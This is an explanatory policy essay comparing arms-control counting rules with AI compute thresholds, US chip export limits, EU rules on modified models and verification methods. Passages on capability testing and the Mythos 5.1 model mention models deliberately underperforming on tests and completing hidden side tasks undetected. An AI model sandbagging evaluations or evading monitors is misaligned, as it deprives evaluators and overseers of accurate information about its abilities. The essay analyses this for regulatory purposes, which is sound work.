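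California has chosen the first approach. Its annual review must include recommendations for keeping the meaning of "frontier model" to a model at the frontier. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might become dangerous later and might require another law. The MIRI draft takes the second approach because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if it were cheap to train.

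The AI Act is less clear about which way its threshold should move. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary so that it reflects "the state of the art", and Recital 111 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing will push more ordinary models over it and could be a reason to raise it.

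The Commission can make the change by delegated act, without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to an update by April, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

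The MTCR's members could leave the 500-kilogram figure unchanged for decades because the weight of a crude nuclear weapon changes little from year to year. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year, which makes a compute threshold harder to maintain.

### Testing what a model can do

If compute is an unreliable guide, regulators could instead test each model on an agreed set of tasks and control those that score above a certain level. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A rule based only on such tests would therefore come too late to stop a dangerous training run from starting.

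Test scores can also depend on how the tester runs the model, including which harness the tester uses. A harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model and passes its actions back. A hypothetical model might score 65 percent with a plain harness and 95 percent with one that helps it keep track of its earlier steps. A law that controlled models scoring above 80 percent would cover this model only if it were tested with the second harness.

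A usable rule based on tests of hacking or biological knowledge would therefore have to specify at least:

- the harness and the tools available to the model
- the time and inference compute allowed for each task
- the number of attempts, and whether the best or the average counts
- whether the developer must switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse

Missile negotiators settled equivalent questions by specifying still air, full fuel tanks and a standard weapons load. The MTCR calculates a rocket's range on the trajectory that takes it farthest, because a buyer could fly it that way. A safety rule should likewise test models with the most effective harness available, since a malicious user could build one. A single plain harness would make models easy to compare, but it could understate what some of them can do.

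Even then, the result would go out of date sooner than a missile's range. Engineers can calculate the best trajectory for a given rocket, but they have no equivalent method for finding the best harness for a model, and someone may write a better one a month after the test. Regulators would need to repeat the tests or set the threshold with a generous margin. Developers might also have a reason to train a model to score below its real ability. START I addressed a similar incentive in missile tests by counting release manoeuvres even when no warhead was released, but testers have no equally simple way to detect a deliberately low score.

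### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they can serve as a first filter, before anyone has determined whether a model is dangerous. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* says that laws use them mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats compute as an initial filter, and discusses capability tests among the possible alternatives. Developers have to plan their compute before a large training run because the chips are expensive, so they know early whether the rule will apply. A small company or a university will hardly ever cross a high threshold by accident.

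Used this way, a threshold that is somewhat too low does little harm, because the developer of a harmless model just has to test it and publish some documents. A threshold that is too high is worse, because a dangerous model may escape attention. That risk is greatest for specialised models, such as those trained on biological data, which might be dangerous in one field after relatively little training. Heim and Koessler consider separate compute thresholds for particular domains, which could help, though regulators would have to define the domains.

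The AI Act is better designed as a filter, because the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below 10^25 floating-point operations and a developer can contest the classification of one above it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are easier to apply, but they cannot cover a small, capable model under their present definitions.

The filter argument offers less support for the MIRI draft's ban, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP based on compute alone unless the technical body made an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The draft does use compute as a filter between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where monitors would watch runs and could pause one if the model showed worrying abilities. But the ban would become less effective as algorithms improved, so the draft also needs its restrictions on research. These would be much harder to verify than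 the compute limit they protect. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out whether a few researchers had discovered a better training method.

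## Chip performance limits and the products designed around them

US export controls on chips are the most direct test of parametric thresholds on AI. Training compute is hard to check from outside, but the chips that supply it are physical goods that a government can count, test and stop at a border. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has defined those chips by numerical performance thresholds. Nvidia, the largest maker, designed new chips that the thresholds did not cover, and the government then changed the thresholds.

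### Three measures of a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has relied mainly on three measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts, so a maker gains nothing by quoting a lower one.

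Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post. Its score is therefore:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, totaled over all its connections in both directions. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep sharing results.

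Performance density relates the processing score to the chip's size:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

A chip that scores 2,400 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 3. The same score on 400 square millimetres would give a density of 6.

### The 2022 rule and slower links

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 and had an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The bureau reviewed most licence applications for such chips under a presumption of denial.

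A maker could avoid the licence requirement by keeping a chip below either threshold. Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed and sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. A chip as fast as the H100 has a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but its maker could export it without this licence as long as its links stayed below 600 gigabytes a second. The limit had to be built in, because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate.

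The effect of a slower link on training speed depends on how long the chips spend exchanging data. Suppose that in each training step a chip calculates for 80 milliseconds and then exchanges 9 gigabytes. At 900 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 10 milliseconds and the step takes 90. At 450, the exchange takes 20 milliseconds and the step takes 100. Halving the bandwidth makes training only 11 percent slower in this example, and engineers can reduce the loss by letting the chip calculate while it sends data.

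A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) similarly reported, without naming products, that some existing chips not covered by the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### Performance density and the H20

The October 2023 rule removed the interconnect bandwidth test (National Law Review, 2023), so a chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were. With that change alone, buyers could still have avoided the rule by combining many small chips that each scored below 4,800. To prevent this, the bureau added a test for performance density, which is high in small modern chips because they pack their processing into little space.

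For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures worked together as follows.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Strictest control | Strictest control | Strictest control | Strictest control |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not covered | Lighter control | Lighter control | Strictest control |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | Lighter control | Strictest control |
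| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the lighter control, an exporter to China could avoid a licence by notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to object. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were covered only if they scored at least 4,800. Below that score, a chip's classification depended partly on how its maker marketed it.

The table's limits leave room for a large, slow data centre chip. A chip could score just under 2,400 without needing a licence if its density stayed below 3.2, which takes about 750 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, was such a chip. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20, which roughly matches the H200's score of 6.6 times 2,400. This time Nvidia gave up most of the processing speed but kept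 fast memory, which neither rule limited. The 2022 interconnect test had excluded traffic between a chip and its working memory.

### Why a slow chip can still run a model well

To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do about two operations per parameter. For a single user, reading the weights usually takes far longer than doing the arithmetic.

The table below uses the H200's published memory speed of 4.8 trillion bytes a second and a hypothetical model with 40 billion parameters, stored as 80 billion bytes. The slower chip, also hypothetical, has the same memory as the H200 but scores 2,400.

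| Time for one token per user | H200 | Slower chip |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 16.7 ms | 16.7 ms |
| Arithmetic for 1 user | 0.08 ms | 0.53 ms |
| Arithmetic for 30 users | 2.4 ms | 16 ms |
| Arithmetic for 200 users | 16 ms | 107 ms |

A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two tasks sets the pace. With up to about 30 users, who share each reading of the weights, the two chips write equally fast. With 200 users the slower chip takes more than six times as long. (The calculation leaves out the memory that each user's conversation needs, which would favour fast memory further.)

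Training resembles the last row because the chip processes a lot of text each time it reads the weights. The processing score is therefore a fair guide to training but a poor one to inference. This matters particularly for long chains of reasoning and reinforcement learning, which both require a model to generate a lot of text.

Until December 2024, the bureau's hardware controls concentrated on processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. New rules that month also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

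### From the H20 to the H200

The United States restricted the H20 in 2025 and then allowed some shipments from that August, according to Nvidia's account in Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed that same month to pay the American government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences. The government's treatment of the H20 thus came to depend on negotiation as well as on the chip's measured performance.

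In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes the chip as roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

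This time the government set the limits to fit existing products, much as SALT II's negotiators had based their definition of a heavy missile on the SS-19. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl puts the MI325X's score at 20,800, 1 percent below the limit.

The January rule also made it harder to design a new chip for the Chinese market. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule could qualify under it. For each product, the total TPP exported to China could not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have had an allowance of zero. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment, whereas in 2022 the bureau had accepted the highest performance claimed in the maker's manual or brochure.

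American buyers might lose more than the export cap measures. IFP (2026) estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both use the same kind of memory. This is probably an upper bound, since it assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply. The rule separately required exporters to certify that their sales would not delay American orders.

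Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason. Beijing had been restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The halt is therefore weak evidence about whether the American thresholds were well chosen.

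### A limit on rented computing

By then many Chinese companies were also renting chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as apparently lawful. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That is about 758 H200s:

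12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758

The bureau adds together sites linked to work as one pool, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An operator can also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts renting them to such customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists no change to the thresholds for individual chips or to January's policy on the H200. At the end of 2026 the United States thus had limits on each chip, on exports of each product and on the total a data centre could rent out.

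The last two are counting rules, with TPP as the unit. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had gone further and given most countries an allowance of 790 million TPP each (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), enough for about 50,000 H200s.

A limit on a data centre's total performance is harder to design around than a limit on each chip, but an operator could still use several data centres, each below 12 million. These sites would be little use for one large training run, which needs fast links between chips. They would work much better for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model.

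### Redesign and smuggling

A company that designs a chip below a threshold and sells it openly is obeying the rule, whereas a smuggler breaks it by getting a controlled chip to a forbidden buyer, for example by giving a false destination. The 2023 rule treated the two separately. It used performance density to address what the bureau called "technical workarounds", and it widened licence requirements to address diversion through other countries. The two problems need different remedies because a better formula does not prevent someone from falsifying shipping papers, and customs checks do not stop the export of a lawful chip that turns out to be too useful.

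Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, would be an example of the second kind of problem if the smuggling allegations against it are true. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that several American agencies wanted to list it as a suspected smuggler.

Renting chips has been harder to classify. In November 2026 the bureau declared that its 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" based in China had always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a China-based company was the main remote user. Holland & Knight notes that the bureau advised companies in breach to report themselves. The bureau's reading fits the rule's wording, although its earlier advice gave operators good reason to read the rule differently. The American and Soviet governments had similar arguments over undefined terms, but here the bureau both wrote the rule and interprets it.

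### Whether the redesigned chips show failure

A limit can still be working when chips are built just under it, because a government that wants to slow an opponent may accept sales of weaker products. The Iskander-E, with an advertised range of 280 kilometres, is less capable than the Russian army's version of the missile, and the MTCR was partly intended to restrict exports to such weaker versions.

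This defence does not work for the A800 and H800. The bureau wanted to restrict the training of advanced AI, but its rule let makers avoid control by reducing the feature that mattered less. By the bureau's own account, uncontrolled chips could train models almost as well as controlled ones.

The defence is stronger for the H20. To match the processing power of 1,000 H200s, a buyer would need about 6,600 chips that score 2,400, with the electricity, space and networking to run them. That is a serious handicap for training, and the bureau had deliberately left chips at that level uncovered. But the H20 remained useful for running models, and a policy meant to limit China's use of AI as well as its development of AI would also have needed a limit on memory.

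Limits on individual units are also weaker for chips than for missiles, because many chips can work together on one job. Two missiles that each carry 480 kilograms cannot deliver a single 960-kilogram warhead, and firing them together does not make either fly farther. A buyer with enough money can make up for much of each chip's shortfall by buying more chips, so a limit on each chip's performance mainly raises the cost of computing unless the government also limits total computing power.

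### What an inspector can learn from the chips

An inspector can use a site's total TPP to calculate an upper limit on the training it could have done. A site with 12 million TPP can perform up to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. If its chips achieve 40 percent of that, they need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. With 8-bit operations they could reach the threshold in about 193 days, because an 8-bit operation has half the weight of a 16-bit one in TPP but counts the same toward the threshold. In either case, the inspector could rule out that the site had completed a training run of that size within a single month.

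The chips alone do not show whether the site has been training models or running them. For example, the November rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, and the bureau has to learn about that use from the company's filing.

Counting chips also cannot show how capable a model is or where its weights have gone. The January rule tried to cover the weights by requiring exporters to verify that cloud customers would not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. A laboratory can confirm a chip's score before the chip leaves the United States but has no comparable test for whether a customer has later copied the model's weights.

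## Counting AI models by type, version and safeguards

Treaties that count missiles by type need a way to decide which missiles are the same type. The same question comes up more often with AI models, because developers keep training a model after release, compress it to run on cheaper chips and sell it with different safeguards, and their customers adapt it further. The European Union has a rule for one of these cases, when a company modifies someone else's model. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not include START I's full system of attribution and variants, so only invented examples can show how that system might work for AI.

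### When a modified model gets a new provider

Under the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name. The Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

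The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to its summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission chose a proportion instead of a fixed amount because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. It initially expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold. The criterion does not apply to a developer's own later work, because the Commission treats everything the developer does from the start of the first large training run as part of the same model. A developer could therefore double a model's compute after release and still have the same model, while another company that added 34 percent would probably have a new one.

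Companies usually want to avoid becoming providers, so they have a reason to argue that a modified model is not new, as the Soviet Union argued about its SS-25 missile. A new provider must document its changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, according to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025).

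Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, object that a cheap modification can change a model's risks substantially. The 400-billion-parameter model in the section on training compute took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

A third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 500,000 times the compute used to train on those 10 million tokens. Even if that training taught the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the modification would fall far below the compute criterion. The Commission could still apply its general test of significant change, but the modifier would have no numerical threshold for judging whether the change was significant.

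If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the European Commission substitutes a lower threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Suppose a company uses 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 percent of the original compute, to modify the 400-billion-parameter model. If the company knows the original figure, its modification falls below the criterion. If it doesn't, the compute it used is more than twice the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company counts as a provider.

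START I's rule for large new bombers also resolved doubts against one side, but that side had the design data. Under the EU rule, the modifier bears the consequences of not knowing data that the original developer has. The modifier has a reason to ask for the figure, but the developer gains little by providing it.

Even the known figures are approximate, because the Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. If both figures were wrong by that much in opposite directions, a modification reported as 20 percent could really be as little as 11 percent or as much as 37 percent.

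### Three modifications of 20 percent

Now suppose that the company modifies the model three times and uses 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP each time.

| Modification | Judged separately | Added to earlier modifications | Compared with the version before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Second | 20 percent | 40 percent | 17 percent |
| Third | 20 percent | 60 percent | 14 percent |

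The company becomes a provider at the second modification if the Commission adds the modifications together, but never reaches the one-third threshold if each is judged separately. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines do not specify which method applies. It advises modifiers to track their total, since the Commission counts compute cumulatively elsewhere. The guidelines refer to the original model, which suggests a fixed baseline like SALT II's, but a fixed baseline prevents gradual change only if the modifications are added together.

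Adding up modifications is harder if three different companies make them. If each uses 20 percent of the original model's training compute, the final model has had 60 percent more training than the original. Under a cumulative rule, the second company would become a provider partly because of the first company's work, which it might know little about. The Commission could address this by requiring each modifier to pass on a record of the compute used.

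Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for a model whose modification falls below the threshold, even though modifiers have no duty to tell the provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers require reports and audit rights in their contracts. But a provider that releases its weights openly could lose the Act's open-source exemptions by adding such terms.

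The one-third criterion also fits poorly with the threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.4 × 10^24. The European Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights, so the total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the added compute is only 30 percent of the original, so on compute alone the company is not a provider. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

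Distillation avoids the question of inheritance because the smaller model has its own weights. Technology's Legal Edge reported that the EU guidelines count the original model's compute towards the smaller model's total, but the guidelines' annex says developers may leave out the compute used to train a parent model. When checking for systemic risk, developers must count the compute used to generate training text that is not publicly accessible. For the 3-billion-parameter model in the earlier section, that would be about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the larger model wrote all 2 trillion tokens. The total would still be well below 10^25 FLOP, so the guidelines do not close the distillation gap, although that section suggested they did.

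### Attributing the best result to every version

Under START I, a new missile type counted as carrying at least the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had tested on it. A similar rule for AI would treat every version of a base model as having the greatest capability that any version had shown in agreed tests. The base model would be the model produced by one large initial training run, and its versions would include every model made by modifying its weights.

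In the invented example below, the rule controls any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of hacking.

| Version of the same base model | Its own score | Attributed score |
|---|---|---|
| General release, trained to refuse hacking requests | 15 percent | 72 percent |
| Version without refusals, for vetted security firms | 72 percent | 72 percent |
| Version fine-tuned to fill in tax forms | 48 percent | 72 percent |
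| Compressed version for phones | 31 percent | 72 percent |

The rule works best for the general release. That version scores 15 percent because it refuses the tasks, and a user who got around the refusals might reach 72 percent. Attribution also saves regulators from testing every small update and prevents a developer from escaping control by submitting only its most restricted version.

The rule probably overcounts the compressed version, which may have permanently lost some of its ability. The tax version is harder to judge, because more fine-tuning might restore what it has lost. A regulator could exempt a version if its developer showed that it stayed below 60 percent even after testers tried to retrain it for hacking. START I treated distinguishable bombers in a similar way. Without such an exemption, developers would have a reason to train small models from scratch instead of compressing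 large ones, even if the compressed models were just as safe.

The EU already has a limited form of attribution. If someone modifies a model that posed systemic risk and becomes the provider of the new version, the European Commission presumes that this version also has high-impact capabilities. The presumption carries over the original model's classification but does not assign a measured capability to the whole model family.

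Because one high score would raise the count for every version, developers would have a reason not to test their models too rigorously, so the agreed tests would have to include a version without safeguards. Anthropic already makes such versions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version made during training. Anthropic also gives outside testers versions with and without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

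In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and no longer seemed hard enough to distinguish between strong models. An attribution rule would have to specify whether an inconclusive score like this counts.

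### How a model could exceed its attributed score

A better harness can raise a model's score after the tests without any change to its weights. The number of warheads START I attributed to a missile was also a limit its owner had to respect. A developer that has published its weights can't promise that nobody will find a better way to use them. A regulator could raise the attributed score later, but that would help only while the developer could still restrict access to the model.

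The developer might also have a stronger version that it uses internally and has never submitted for testing, or the model might score below its real ability. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But it also rated the model among the most capable it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A low score from such a model is less reassuring than one from a weaker model.

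START I's 40 percent rule guarded against untested warheads by setting a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight. A similar rule for AI could assume that a model is at least as capable as others trained with the same compute, unless its developer showed otherwise. The EU's presumption above 10^25 FLOP is a rough version of this. Compute is a weaker basis for such a rule than throw-weight, which physically limits what a missile can carry, because a well-trained model can be far more capable than others that used the same compute.

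### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 as two configurations with "identical model weights". Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users, and in early September only certain American organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

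The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June and also shared one underlying model. If a user asked Fable 5 for help with certain cyber, biology or chemistry tasks, the system passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). According to Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards*, Anthropic describes this safeguard layer as a configuration applied when the model runs, separate from the weights. The company could therefore turn one product into the other without retraining the model.

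Whether a safeguard is more like a removed capability or a reversible marking depends on how the developer built it and who holds the weights.

| Safeguard | What an ordinary user can do | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filter that blocks or redirects requests | Try to trick it | Run the model without it |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Try to trick it | Fine-tune the model to stop refusing |
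| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Supply the missing facts in the request | Train the model on the missing material |

Fable's filters restrict users as long as Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, because users can't access the software that applies the filters. The filters wouldn't restrict someone who had stolen the weights, just as a symbol painted on a bomber doesn't change what the bomber can do. Leaving dangerous material out of training is closer to removing a capability, though a determined owner could put some of it back. The converted B-52Hs fall between these two cases, because reversing their conversion takes parts and electrical work.

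A product name is also a poor way to define a variant. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. The company relaxes the biology safeguards through one programme and planned to relax the cyber safeguards through another, so two approved customers could have different versions of Mythos. A rule would have to list which safeguards are switched on and which tests each has passed.

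The European Commission counts safeguards towards a developer's duty to reduce risk, but does not exempt a model from the systemic-risk class because of them. New START similarly counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile, whatever warhead it held. Giving models with the same weights the same classification, whatever their safeguards, seems the right default. A regulator could still put lighter conditions on the general release while the developer controls the weights and the safeguards hold up under testing. If the weights leaked, the regulator would have to assume that anyone who obtained them could use the model without safeguards.

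### The June 2026 export order

The US government had to decide how to treat two such variants within days of their release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company then disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026) but kept Opus 4.8 available.

Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

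The order applied to both products, as it would if the regulator doubted the safeguard that separated them. But the government did not publish the text, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so it is unclear whether the shared weights were the reason. The affected companies and customers also had no published standard for when a safeguard is good enough to justify separate treatment. START I's consultative commission let governments argue about such questions, though it could not guarantee an answer.

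### Counting copies

START I counted warheads by multiplying the number of deployed launchers by the warheads attributed to each missile. This worked because missiles and launchers are expensive and slow to build. A model's weights, however, are a computer file. At two bytes per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy to another data centre in about 11 minutes.

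The number of copies is therefore a poor thing to limit. A copy needs chips to run, so chips are the closest equivalent of launchers, and a limit on chips restricts how many copies can run at once. It restricts small models much less, because a compressed version may run on a single computer. A treaty could limit large-scale use of a powerful model by limiting chips, but it could not prevent one person from using one copy to plan an attack.

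Copying also weakens any rule about who may hold a model. A country that gives a missile to another country no longer has it, but a developer can hand over a model's weights and still have them. A foreign agency can also steal the weights without removing the original.

### What an inspector could check

A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the photograph will not show which version of a model the chips are running. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that INF Treaty inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They argue that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what a model can do from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz think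 these methods do not yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

That is a problem for measuring capability. Confirming a model's identity should be easier, and an inspector could combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | Large sites, and when they expand | What the chips are doing |
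| Chip inventories | The most compute a site could supply | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Training records | How much training a version had, and which model it came from | Training that the developer left out |
| Fingerprints of weights | Whether two files are identical | What the model can do |

A cryptographic fingerprint is a short number that a standard program calculates from a file. Making a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so a regulator could use fingerprints to check that a developer had deployed the version it submitted for testing. New START used serial numbers on missiles in much the same way. But an operator could show inspectors the approved file and run another, so inspectors would also need to check what was loaded on the chips.

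Changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint that looks unrelated to the old one. Fingerprints therefore can't show that two versions belong to the same family, and both a cumulative modification rule and an attribution rule would require a way to show this. Fingerprints also wouldn't distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, since the two have the same weights, so an inspector would have to examine the software around the model.

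Training records could establish the family connection if each record listed the fingerprints before and after a modification. The developer could falsify records, but inspectors could check a sample by repeating parts of the training. Suppose a developer divides its records into 10,000 equal segments and falsifies 500 of them. An inspector who repeats 50 segments chosen at random has a 92 percent chance of including at least one false segment, and uses only 0.5 percent of the original compute. The developer would have to save the model's weights at many points and let inspectors use its training data. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences in the results, because chips do not always perform the same calculation in the same order.

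Baker focuses on chips and large training runs rather than finished models. Mechanisms built into advanced chips would report how companies used the chips, and inspectors would check that the chips were present and had not been tampered with. Baker concluded in 2023 that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control, but only if substantial preparation came first. Engineers would have to develop affordable methods that did not expose the developer's data and software to spies, and governments would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

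Neither Baker's study nor the MIRI draft treaty shows that such a system works in practice, and in 2026 Fujimoto and Benz still considered arms control unprepared for advanced AI models. Inspectors are closer to verifying how much computing took place than to verifying what the resulting model can do.

Secret sites are a further danger. Baker found that early nuclear inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Later, stronger systems also used intelligence tips and investigated suspect sites, and had no known major failures. For AI, inspectors could use chip sales and shipments to look for large undeclared data centres. They would be much less likely to find a stolen copy of a model that needs only a few chips. The think tank CERRE (2025) suggests that cloud companies and online platforms that host many models could help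 with monitoring. They could compare the files they host with a register of fingerprints, but a user could defeat a simple comparison by changing one weight before uploading the file.
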